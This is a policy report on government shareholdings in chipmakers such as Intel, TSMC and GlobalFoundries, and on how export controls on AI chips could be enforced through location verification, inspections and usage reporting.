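# State ownership of chip companies and the enforcement of controls on AI chips

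## AI chips, export controls and forms of state ownership

Several governments own part of companies that make computer chips. The United States holds shares in Intel, Taiwan in TSMC, Japan in Rapidus, France and Italy in STMicroelectronics, the emirate of Abu Dhabi in GlobalFoundries, and China in SMIC. Some of these governments also restrict who may buy AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, of which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed building some of these restrictions into the chips themselves, with features that could help show where a chip is or how heavily it has been used. A government that owns shares in a chip company might find such controls easier to introduce, since it can press managers to adopt them. But it might also enforce them less strictly, since a fine or a lost sale would cost the government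 money too.

States control AI chips because chips are the part of AI that is easiest to find and withhold. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it quickly, but only a handful of factories make advanced chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the usual argument. Large training runs are detectable because the buildings that house them draw a great deal of power. Access to advanced chips is excludable because governments can license their sale. Computing power is quantifiable, and the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model roughly indicates what it can do. Specialists call this kind of policy compute governance. But Ansari notes that more efficient algorithms, and training spread over many sites, reduce what a government gains by controlling chips, and that the concentration of manufacturing on which hardware controls depend will not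 last indefinitely.

### One chip, from designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs data-centre GPUs and writes their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, but other companies manufacture them. Nvidia knows exactly what each chip can do and can give it a unique identity. It knows less about where the chip ends up, because many of its chips reach their users through server makers and distributors, and sales records are based on invoices. Intel (2026), responding to a shareholder proposal that touched on its business in China, counted its Chinese revenue by customers' billing location. This is ordinary accounting, but it reveals little about where chips are used, since a sale billed to Singapore counts as a Singapore sale even if the buyer installs the chip elsewhere.

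The design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC. Factories in Taiwan make over 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A foundry knows who placed the order, and its engineers can usually tell a large AI processor from a phone chip. But a front company can hide who is behind the order, and the foundry seldom learns who buys the finished product.

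Next, a packager joins the bare piece of silicon to stacks of fast memory and seals them into a unit that fits on a circuit board. TSMC packages many AI chips itself, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor package others. A packager knows how many working chips came off its line and where it shipped them, which is normally to another factory.

Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn then mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and sell complete servers or racks. They are often the first companies in the chain to have a delivery address for the buyer, though the address may belong to a reseller or a warehouse.

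The data-centre operator knows the most about where a chip is, since its staff can walk to the rack and read the serial number. If it rents the machines out as a cloud provider, it also holds records on its customers. Ansari lists hardware configuration, chip-hours, power draw and network use among the data that providers already log for billing and fraud detection. Each provider sees only its own machines, so if a customer splits a job among several providers, none of them has a complete record. The cloud customer knows what the work is for but may not know where the chip is.

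Organizations later in a chip's supply chain know more about where it is than the companies that made it. Only the designer, which writes the firmware, can change how the chip behaves. A government therefore needs the designer's cooperation to make a chip report its location, and the operator's cooperation to check that report.

### Export licences and diversion

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled chip to a given buyer or country, often with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later. An exporter first classifies its product. The control list has one entry for advanced chips and another for computers that contain them, and both use performance thresholds. The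 exporter then determines whether the destination, buyer and intended use require a licence. If so, the exporter applies for one and names the parties. BIS consults other departments and refuses the application, grants it, or grants it with conditions on who may use the chips and whether the buyer may pass them on. American rules also reach many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the rules cover certain foreign products that depend on American technology or software.

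Officials decide whether to license a transaction before the chip leaves the country. Ansari argues that the controls depend on abilities they do not supply: checking who uses a chip after the sale, detecting shipments through third countries, and stopping a barred company from renting equivalent computing power or assembling it from weaker chips.

Diversion is the transfer of a controlled chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. It often begins with a sale that looks lawful, in which a company in a permitted country orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. The company may be a real business that diverts chips on the side, or someone may have set it up for the purpose. Once the servers arrive, the buyer sends them on, perhaps through a second reseller and with a customs form that describes them as something else. Each extra company in the chain further separates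 the exporter from the final user, and investigators have to establish whether the exporter was careless, complicit or deceived. Diversion can also happen without moving the chip, if its owner lets a forbidden customer use it remotely in breach of the licence.

Two proposed controls apply after a chip is sold. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. Usage reporting gives a regulator or auditor records of who uses AI chips, how much, and for what kind of work. Ansari judges that cloud providers' records could serve this purpose now, but that tamper-resistant meters on the chip itself still need research and development.

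### Forms of state ownership

As CSIS explains, a government with a 10 percent stake in a company owns a tenth of it and has a proportional claim on its profits and assets. Depending on the terms, a stake can also give the government a say in the company's decisions, and governments have chosen arrangements that give them very different amounts of influence.

The lightest form of state ownership is the passive stake, a minority shareholding without board seats or a say in management. The US government holds such a stake in Intel. It has no director on the board and, according to CSIS, has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government paid for its shares by converting $8.9 billion in grants, which Intel had already won, according to court documents reported in *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips,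 2026) values the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. A shareholder exposed to swings of that size has an interest in the company's fortunes even if it never votes.

A golden share, by contrast, gives a government a great deal of power for almost no money. It lets the government veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns. The U.S. government took one in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company. A golden share's value for export enforcement depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over moving the headquarters abroad doesn't help, and a government that wanted to block sales to a suspicious distributor would have to write that power into the share's terms. Even then, it could only block the company's decisions, not make its engineers write new firmware.

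A controlling stake is one large enough to choose the board, which in turn chooses the chief executive. More than half the votes guarantees this, but a smaller stake can be enough when the other shares are spread among many owners. The clearest example among chipmakers is Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries. Mubadala reported in its *Schedule 13G* (2026), a disclosure to the American securities regulator, that it held 399.6 million of the company's 548.7 million shares, or 72.82 percent, on 30 June 2026.

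Mubadala is also an example of a state investment fund, a type of holder that can own a stake of any size. Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026) describes Mubadala as a sovereign wealth fund that seeks sustainable financial returns for its shareholder, the government of Abu Dhabi. In May 2026 it sold $1.8 billion of GlobalFoundries shares and kept its majority stake. Other funds have an industrial purpose. China set up its main chip fund to build a domestic industry, and profit is only one of its aims. A fund's mandate matters for enforcement because its managers answer for the goals in it, and neither kind of fund is likely to have policing the resale of chips as a goal.

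Finally, a government can take a share of a company's sales revenue without owning any of the company. CSIS points out that the United States has no stake in Nvidia or in AMD, another designer of AI chips, but receives part of their revenue from China in exchange for allowing certain sales there. Under a revenue share, the government's income depends on the exports it licenses, whereas a shareholder gains when the whole company does well.

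These arrangements have multiplied quickly in the United States. In *美政府企業持股規模擴大 英特爾部位市值逾400億美元*, a Taiwanese news article from July, 吳 (2026) reports about 30 federal equity or near-equity deals, in which the government originally invested $26.7 billion through at least four agencies. No single office manages or discloses them all.

The main state holdings in chip manufacturers are as follows.

| Country | Company | State's share | Holder | Place in the supply chain |
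|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel | About 8.6% (March 2026) | Department of Commerce | Designer and foundry |
| Taiwan | TSMC | About 6.4% (end of 2024) | National Development Fund | Foundry and packager; makes AI chips for Nvidia and AMD |
| Japan | Rapidus | Minority stake and golden share | Information-technology Promotion Agency | New foundry, preparing to make advanced chips |
| France and Italy | STMicroelectronics | About 27.5% (end of 2024) | Joint holding company of the two states | Designs and makes mainly car, industrial and consumer chips |
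| United Arab Emirates | GlobalFoundries | 72.82% (June 2026) | Mubadala, for Abu Dhabi | Foundry for less advanced chips |
| China | SMIC | About 14% and about 8% (end of 2024) | A state telecoms group and the national chip fund | Foundry; makes AI chips for Huawei |

Only the GlobalFoundries percentage is an exact figure from a recent filing. The Intel percentage is the government's 433.3 million shares divided by the 5.013 billion that Intel had outstanding on 1 March 2026. It is lower than the 9.9 percent that most accounts still quote from the original deal, partly because Intel has since sold shares to other investors, including Nvidia. It also counts shares that the government has not yet received. Intel's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 listed 143 million of them as still in escrow, pending payments under a federal programme. The figures for TSMC, STMicroelectronics and SMIC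 are rounded and nearly two years old, so they show scale but not today's exact holdings. Rapidus is unlisted and is raising capital in rounds, so Japan's stake can change with each one.

All six companies are manufacturers, and neither Nvidia nor AMD is among them. The states have bought into chipmaking mostly to secure supply, but chip designers control the firmware, and server makers and data centres know where the chips are. Intel is a partial exception because it also designs AI chips.

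The state that owns a chip company is not always the one that regulates its exports. Abu Dhabi owns most of GlobalFoundries, but the company has its head office in New York State and exports from there under American rules, so BIS loses nothing if it fines the company. In Intel's case, the US Department of Commerce both holds the government's shares and issues the export licences.

### Three tests for the evidence

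It is hard to tell whether state ownership helps or hinders chip controls, because governments that buy shares in chip companies were usually already intervening in the industry. Three questions help separate the effect of the shares from other factors.

A state's stake in a chip company strengthens enforcement only if it adds a power the state lacked, such as a seat where directors discuss suspicious customers, a contractual right to information, or a vote that could change the management. Receiving dividends does not add to the power of a government that can already attach conditions to a licence, demand records and prosecute. The Intel holding appears to add little because, as 吳 reports, it came without board seats, governance rights or special rights to information. A majority holding such as Mubadala's seems more likely to add such powers.

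Governments use their influence over companies for many purposes, such as keeping factories open, protecting jobs and steering investment towards home. Such interventions show that the owner can influence the company, but not that it cares about chip diversion. Better evidence that a government had used its power for chip controls would be a state shareholder that demanded stricter checks on distributors, or told a company to add location verification before any law required it. Private pressure leaves few records, so a lack of public examples makes such use less likely but doesn't rule it out.

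State ownership could lead to regulatory forbearance, a regulator's failure to act against a violation it could punish. A small fine proves little by itself, because the violation may have been minor or the evidence weak. Stronger evidence would be a difference in penalties, licence decisions or delays between the owned firm and companies that sold similar products and behaved in similar ways. The government could also favour the owned firm by treating its competitors harshly. CSIS sees a conflict between the government's role as an investor in one company and its role as a regulator of firms across the industry. Good comparisons are scarce. Nvidia and AMD would be the natural ones for Intel, but the revenue share gives the government a financial interest in those two companies as well.

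## How location verification and usage reporting work, and which firms must supply them

A state's shares in a chip company can help enforce chip controls only if that company does some of the work the controls require. That work includes putting a secret key into each chip, running the servers that test where the chip is, and counting the hours that customers rent it. Different companies do these jobs, and governments own shares in only some of them.

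*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the possible checks into three groups. End-location verification checks whether a chip is still in a permitted place. End-user verification checks whether the organization that buys or rents it is a legitimate customer. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. A chip that never moves can still fail the end-user check if its owner rents it to a barred company. The paper considers only methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year.

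### Timing a signed reply

The best-known way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The procedure has four steps:

1. During manufacturing, each chip receives a secret key that never leaves it. The designer issues a certificate that lets others recognise signatures made with the key.
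2. A server at a known location, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The signed reply is a form of attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of its identity, firmware or state. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has the parts needed for attestation. Ansari describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and signed reports that another processor can check.

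If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between the chip and the server obeys

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

The signal covers the distance twice, hence the division by two. *Quantum position verification*, a cryptography paper, gives the same bound for any device that immediately returns a random message. If the chip needs time to compute its signature, *t* grows and the bound loosens, but a distant chip still cannot appear close.

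Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 5 / 2 = 750 km away. It is therefore not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a round trip over that distance would take more than 17 milliseconds even on a perfect connection.

Real signals mostly travel through optical fibre, where light covers only about 200 km in a millisecond. At that speed the same reply would put the chip within 500 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that no smuggler can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, even with a radio or satellite link. But many chips that are where their owners say they are will then fail the test, because ordinary internet traffic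 is much slower. From some trials with real connection times, IAPS guessed that this could happen in more than half of cases. Traffic often takes a roundabout route. In the data IAPS used, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is some nine times farther away.

An unsigned technical proposal with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have each landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the fastest, since congestion can only slow a message down. Several landmarks would measure the same chip, which must lie where their circles overlap. An AI chip usually can't manage an internet connection by itself, so the server's ordinary processor would pass its signed messages along. The owner would have to let these messages through the firewall. Investigators would look only at chips that failed the check repeatedly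 over hours or days.

### What a quick reply leaves open

The bound gives only a maximum distance. Kuala Lumpur, much of Sumatra and the data centres of Johor, just across the strait, are all within 750 km of Singapore. If a licence names one building in Singapore, the 5-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is there or who is using it.

A slow reply is even weaker evidence of where a chip is. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 6,000 km, so it could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a bad connection. A chip that doesn't reply might be smuggled, broken or still in its box. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage. A missing reply is useful evidence only if the owner must respond by a certain date and the regulator has a list of chips that should be responding.

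Smugglers can interfere with the timing, but the effect depends on how the regulator uses it. Adding delay makes the circle larger, so a chip that must be shown to be outside China fails the test. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, argues that attackers can only add delay. IAPS disagrees, because a smuggler could reduce the delay by leasing dark fibre, unused optical cable that carries private traffic with little congestion. Both can be right. Dark fibre cannot carry signals faster than the physical limit, but it can defeat a test that a regulator has calibrated to normal internet speeds to avoid failing chips that are where they should be. IAPS estimated that a line of about 100 km, enough to connect Kaliningrad in Russia with Gdansk in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Anyone running a large cluster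 of smuggled chips could afford this.

Stealing the key would defeat even the strict version of the test. A computer in Singapore could then sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the replies would arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting this key as the main security problem. A smuggler who has the chip can take it to a laboratory to try to extract the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

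The landmarks need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a chip there would have to reply in about a millisecond to show that it was not on the mainland. In western Europe or South America, a few landmarks might be enough for a whole region.

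This equipment is inexpensive. IAPS estimates that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald, one of whom works at the same institute, estimate under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. The cost of investigating chips that fail verification is more uncertain.

### Inspections, inventories and returned chips

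An inspector can check whether the chip is in a particular building, which timing cannot establish. The inspector visits the data centre, reads serial numbers from a sample of machines and compares them with a list. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but invasive and costly, and would reserve them for risky exports.

BIS often lacks a reliable list of the chips at a site. It knows what quantities exporters have applied to send and have shipped, but these records do not show what a building contains today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centres with a special approval, Data Center Validated End User status, must keep them and report twice a year.

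Serial numbers can also mislead. American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men connected with the server maker Supermicro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. They recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs, and suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as a stronger check. Attestation and inspection work well together because the chip's signature identifies it and the inspector can see where it is.

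Inspecting a site remotely is cheaper than sending an inspector. Staff can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

They rate random inspections more highly, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. Removing a few chips should not be a great burden, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that the operator already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. But embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake, and BIS would need a register of who owns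 each chip.

### Who uses the chips, and how much

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and basic company records before a sale. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the names of the ultimate owners and running an automated search for links to sanctioned companies. They judge this extra check moderately effective. A well-designed front company can still pass it, and it covers the buyer only at the time of purchase.

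Usage reporting continues after the sale and can draw on records from the chip, the data-centre operator and the cloud provider.

An H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access, traffic to other chips and power use. Engineers designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner because firmware interfaces give access to them. A tamper-resistant meter would be harder to falsify, though even a perfect one would not identify the customer. In one design Ansari describes, small security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough new chips are in use.

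The cloud provider knows the name and can match it to the chip-hours and power use that it already logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers calculate each customer's total use as follows:

*total operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips*

If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40 percent of that rate, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A provider that cannot measure that percentage has to assume one, and if it assumes 40 percent when the true figure is 20, its report will show twice the real use.

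Under this proposal, providers would report twice a year to BIS or to an approved auditor. They would also need to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud, so that they could catch customers who split their work among several providers. This is mostly a plan for future rules, since American export regulations did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026.

Attestation would make such reports harder to fake, because a signed statement can show that a usage figure came from a genuine chip running approved firmware. In principle, a chip could also prove that a customer's total computation stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its training data, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Ansari found in April 2026 that the version on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support work spread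 across several chips, and training a leading AI model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

Outside measurements can reveal some information about the type of work chips are doing. Training an AI model tends to keep power use high for long periods and to move a lot of data between chips. Power use alone is a poor guide, since climate simulations also use a lot of power for weeks. Ansari reports that software using power and data-movement signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything. A customer trying to hide training could add misleading activity or split the job between providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against these methods. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements would catch a determined government, though they think temporary access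 to the code could help.

In a different approach, the operator accounts for all the hours its chips were running. It declares each job, and an inspector repeats a sample of the jobs on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If the declared jobs use nearly all the available time, too little remains for a large secret one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting the evidence by recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This accounting would not reveal chips the operator had failed to declare, and the size of a job does not reveal its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power.

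The table compares their ratings with Ansari's, which place 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Invasive | Deployable now |
| Random return of chips | Location | High | Relatively invasive | Not rated |
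| Timed, signed replies | Location | High | Not invasive | Near-term, if done in software |
| Directed video tour | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive | Not rated |
| Export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive | Not rated |
| Stricter customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive | Near-term, for cloud customers |
| Audits of cloud use | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive | Deployable now, for the underlying records |
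| Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Use | Not rated | Not rated | Needs research and development |

Avellar and Grunewald based their ratings on judgement and did not test the methods. They rate timed replies "high", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced organizations with state backing. That seems generous, because IAPS, whose work they rely on, expects that such organizations could sometimes evade the method. IAPS still favours it, arguing that it would catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the rest.

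### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill, which is in Congress, would require location checks. The association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia had told him something different in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, by Foster's account, Nvidia's representatives responded to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker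 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relies on the same interview, so it adds no independent support.

Foster is only one witness and has a bill to promote, but other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and notes that prototypes already run on H100s. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cited two people with knowledge of Google's operations who said that the company already tracked its own AI chips. A regulator would have a harder task than Google, because other firms would own the chips and the buildings and might try to deceive it.

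Much of the disagreement comes from using "feasible" in two senses. The prototypes show that a chip can sign a reply and a server can time it. It is less clear whether the system would work for very large numbers of chips in dozens of countries without wrongly flagging many honest owners. Trade associations want proof at a global scale before any mandate, and the CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can supply such proof without first deploying the technology. A trial in a few countries could measure the most useful number, which is the share of correctly located chips that fail the check in normal operation. IAPS guesses that more than half would fail under the strictest speed limit, which suggests that the trade associations' worry has some basis.

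But the worry applies only to timed replies. Bot Mutiny says the bill would also accept inspections or companies' own declarations, which are plainly possible. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that timed replies would be the most cost-effective option.

Opponents also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. This is a reason to design the features carefully, and perhaps to prefer inspections at sensitive sites, but it doesn't show that the technology fails. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill it examined did not explain how anyone would verify a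 chip's location if attackers had compromised the trusted part of the chip.

### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

Nvidia has built much of what a timed test needs. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, also citing Reuters, describes an optional feature that uses the chip's security functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate it. Avellar and Grunewald expect the feature to appear first on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100.

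Nvidia presents the software as a management tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that customers can use it to supervise their machines and check their condition, and that Nvidia opposed a proposal to install hardware trackers. *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock*, from the investor site Parameter, lists internet addresses and time stamps among the data collected, and quotes Nvidia describing the system as "read-only telemetry" that cannot switch a chip off. An internet address is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a timed reply, since a cheap relay service can make a computer in one country appear to be in another.

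The software is weak as an enforcement tool because customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers will not. To fix this, Nvidia would have to make replies compulsory through its firmware or sales contracts, and someone would have to pass the results to BIS. When *MIT Technology Review* asked in October whether the software could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly, but said in a statement that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. That argument concerns whether tracking is worthwhile, and it leaves the impression that Nvidia's reluctance is more commercial or political than technical, although Foster says he never asked why the company had not adopted tracking voluntarily.

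### Which companies do the work, and where states hold shares

The table matches each task to a type of company and shows where governments own shares. The third column covers the six state holdings in chip manufacturers introduced earlier and notes where states also own other companies at that stage.

| Task | Who does it | State shareholdings |
|---|---|---|
| Design the key storage; write firmware that signs replies | Designer | None in Nvidia or AMD; United States in Intel, which designs some AI chips |
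| Make the silicon; count wafers and working chips | Foundry | Taiwan in TSMC; China in SMIC; United States in Intel; Japan in Rapidus |
| Put keys into chips and record their identities | Foundry or packager, following the designer's instructions | Taiwan in TSMC; United States in Intel |
| Assemble and count finished units | Packager | Taiwan in TSMC; United States in Intel |
| Match chips to servers; check the buyer and delivery address | Server maker | None of the six |
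| Run or rent landmark servers | Designer | None in Nvidia or AMD |
| Let chips reply; keep inventories; admit inspectors | Operator | None of the six, though Gulf state funds own shares in some operators |
| Record and report customers' use | Operator, as cloud provider | None of the six, with the same exception |

Most of these holdings are in companies that cannot carry out location verification themselves. Avellar and Grunewald assign both the firmware update and the landmark network to designers such as Nvidia and AMD. No stake in TSMC, however large, would let Taiwan change Nvidia's firmware. The table omits GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics because they do not make leading AI chips.

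Intel is the exception because it could carry out the first four tasks in the table for its own products. It could therefore be used to test built-in controls, but it could not add them to the Nvidia chips that most smugglers want.

A foundry could still help by counting the chips it makes. If it delivers 1,000 wafers with 50 working chips on each, about 50,000 chips should later appear in packages, servers and data centres. Some products contain two large chips, so the packager's count of finished units is easier to compare with sales. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC dominates both the manufacture and packaging of leading AI processors. Its records from these two stages could therefore cover most of the world's supply.

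Such a total would show how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which estimated the worldwide total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to smaller known companies and to owners it could not identify. Exact production counts would replace the estimated total, but regulators would still need sales and inventory records to find the missing chips.

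Factories can also give every chip an identity that companies further down the supply chain can check. The designer decides how the keys work and which certificates to trust, but the identity is added to the chip during manufacturing or testing. A record made then would let an inspector tell a real chip from a relabelled one. The factory would need monitoring, because a smuggler could use a copied key for years. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single safeguard is enough at this stage and recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

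A foundry can investigate its customers, which may expose a front company that orders AI chips for a barred designer. BIS already requires foundries that make certain advanced chips to report every quarter on some of the designers they supply. It imposed that duty by regulation, without the United States owning any shares in TSMC.

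## What a government shareholder can demand

The best argument for state ownership is that rules and contracts cannot cover every case. An export licence can require a company to check its distributors' addresses, but it cannot list every sign that a distributor is a front for someone else. In cases the rules don't cover, the owner or someone the owner chose usually decides what the company does.

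The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government can run a prison itself or pay a contractor to do it. A contract can fix the number of guards, but it cannot fully specify how they should treat prisoners. Whoever runs the prison can therefore make changes that the contract does not cover. Some save money but make the prison worse, while others improve it.

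Let *e* be the effort that the manager puts into cutting costs, measured in dollars. Let *c*(*e*) be the savings and *b*(*e*) the damage to quality. The best amount of cost-cutting for society is the point at which one more dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the damage:

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

A private contractor keeps the savings and does not pay for the damage, so it goes on cutting until

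*c*′(*e*) = 1

which is too far. A government that owns the prison can refuse the harmful changes. But its manager needs permission for every change and keeps only part of any gain, and so makes too little effort either to save money or to improve the prison.

A chip company might make a harmful saving by shrinking the team that investigates its distributors. Suppose this saves $5 million a year, but the chips that evade the controls as a result do $20 million of damage to national security. A private company that has followed every written rule keeps the $5 million, whereas a state that controlled the company could tell it to retain the investigators.

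Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for public ownership is strongest where cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. AI chips may meet the first condition but clearly fail the second, because location verification is itself an innovation and engineers in a state-run company might have little reason to develop it. A government can also change its export rules without a chip company's consent, whereas it would have to renegotiate its contract with a private prison operator, so ownership would add less to its power over chip companies than over prisons.

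The argument depends on the owner's right to make decisions, which economists call residual control. A controlling stake gives a government this right, although the directors still owe duties to the company and its other shareholders. A golden share only lets the government veto certain decisions, and a passive stake gives it no decision rights unless a contract adds them.

### The terms of the Intel stake

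The US government's stake in Intel is unusually well documented because Intel had to file the contracts with the securities regulator. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August 2025 describes an agreement to issue up to 433,323,000 shares to the Commerce Department at the announced price of $20.47 each. In return, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded. Of this, $5.695 billion came from Intel's remaining grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.175 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

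Commerce received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The remaining 158.7 million went into escrow, and Commerce receives one of them for every $20 that the Secure Enclave programme pays Intel. If the programme ends with money still unpaid, Commerce gets half of the shares left in escrow for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

Commerce has no seat on Intel's board and very little freedom in how it votes. It must support every director and proposal that the board recommends and oppose any that the board does not. If another shareholder proposed that Intel add location verification to its AI chips and the board disagreed, Commerce would normally have to vote against the proposal, even if its own bureau, BIS, wanted companies to adopt the technology.

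Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025) lists the exceptions. Commerce can vote as it likes on any action that would breach the agreement or make it much harder for Intel to carry out, and on attempts to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the federal government. It never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. A lawyer might argue that a proposal to resist chip controls would damage that relationship. But shareholders seldom vote on such matters, because managers choose the distributors and decide what goes into a chip.

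In practice, the deal let Intel's directors use the government's votes. Richard Paisner, a shareholder suing over the deal, argues in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that the board could have issued non-voting shares but took the voting power for itself. However the court rules, this arrangement is the opposite of the control that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny had in mind.

The deal also gives Commerce no special right to information. Intel promised Commerce certain documents, but only to help Commerce sell its shares, and Intel can meet most of that promise by publishing its usual financial reports. Like other shareholders, Commerce could presumably use a Delaware law that lets investors inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose. Paisner obtained internal board documents this way, although Intel refused his first request. Since Delaware narrowed the law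 in 2025, it has mainly covered formal records such as minutes and papers prepared for directors. A list of the customers who received a particular batch of chips would probably not qualify.

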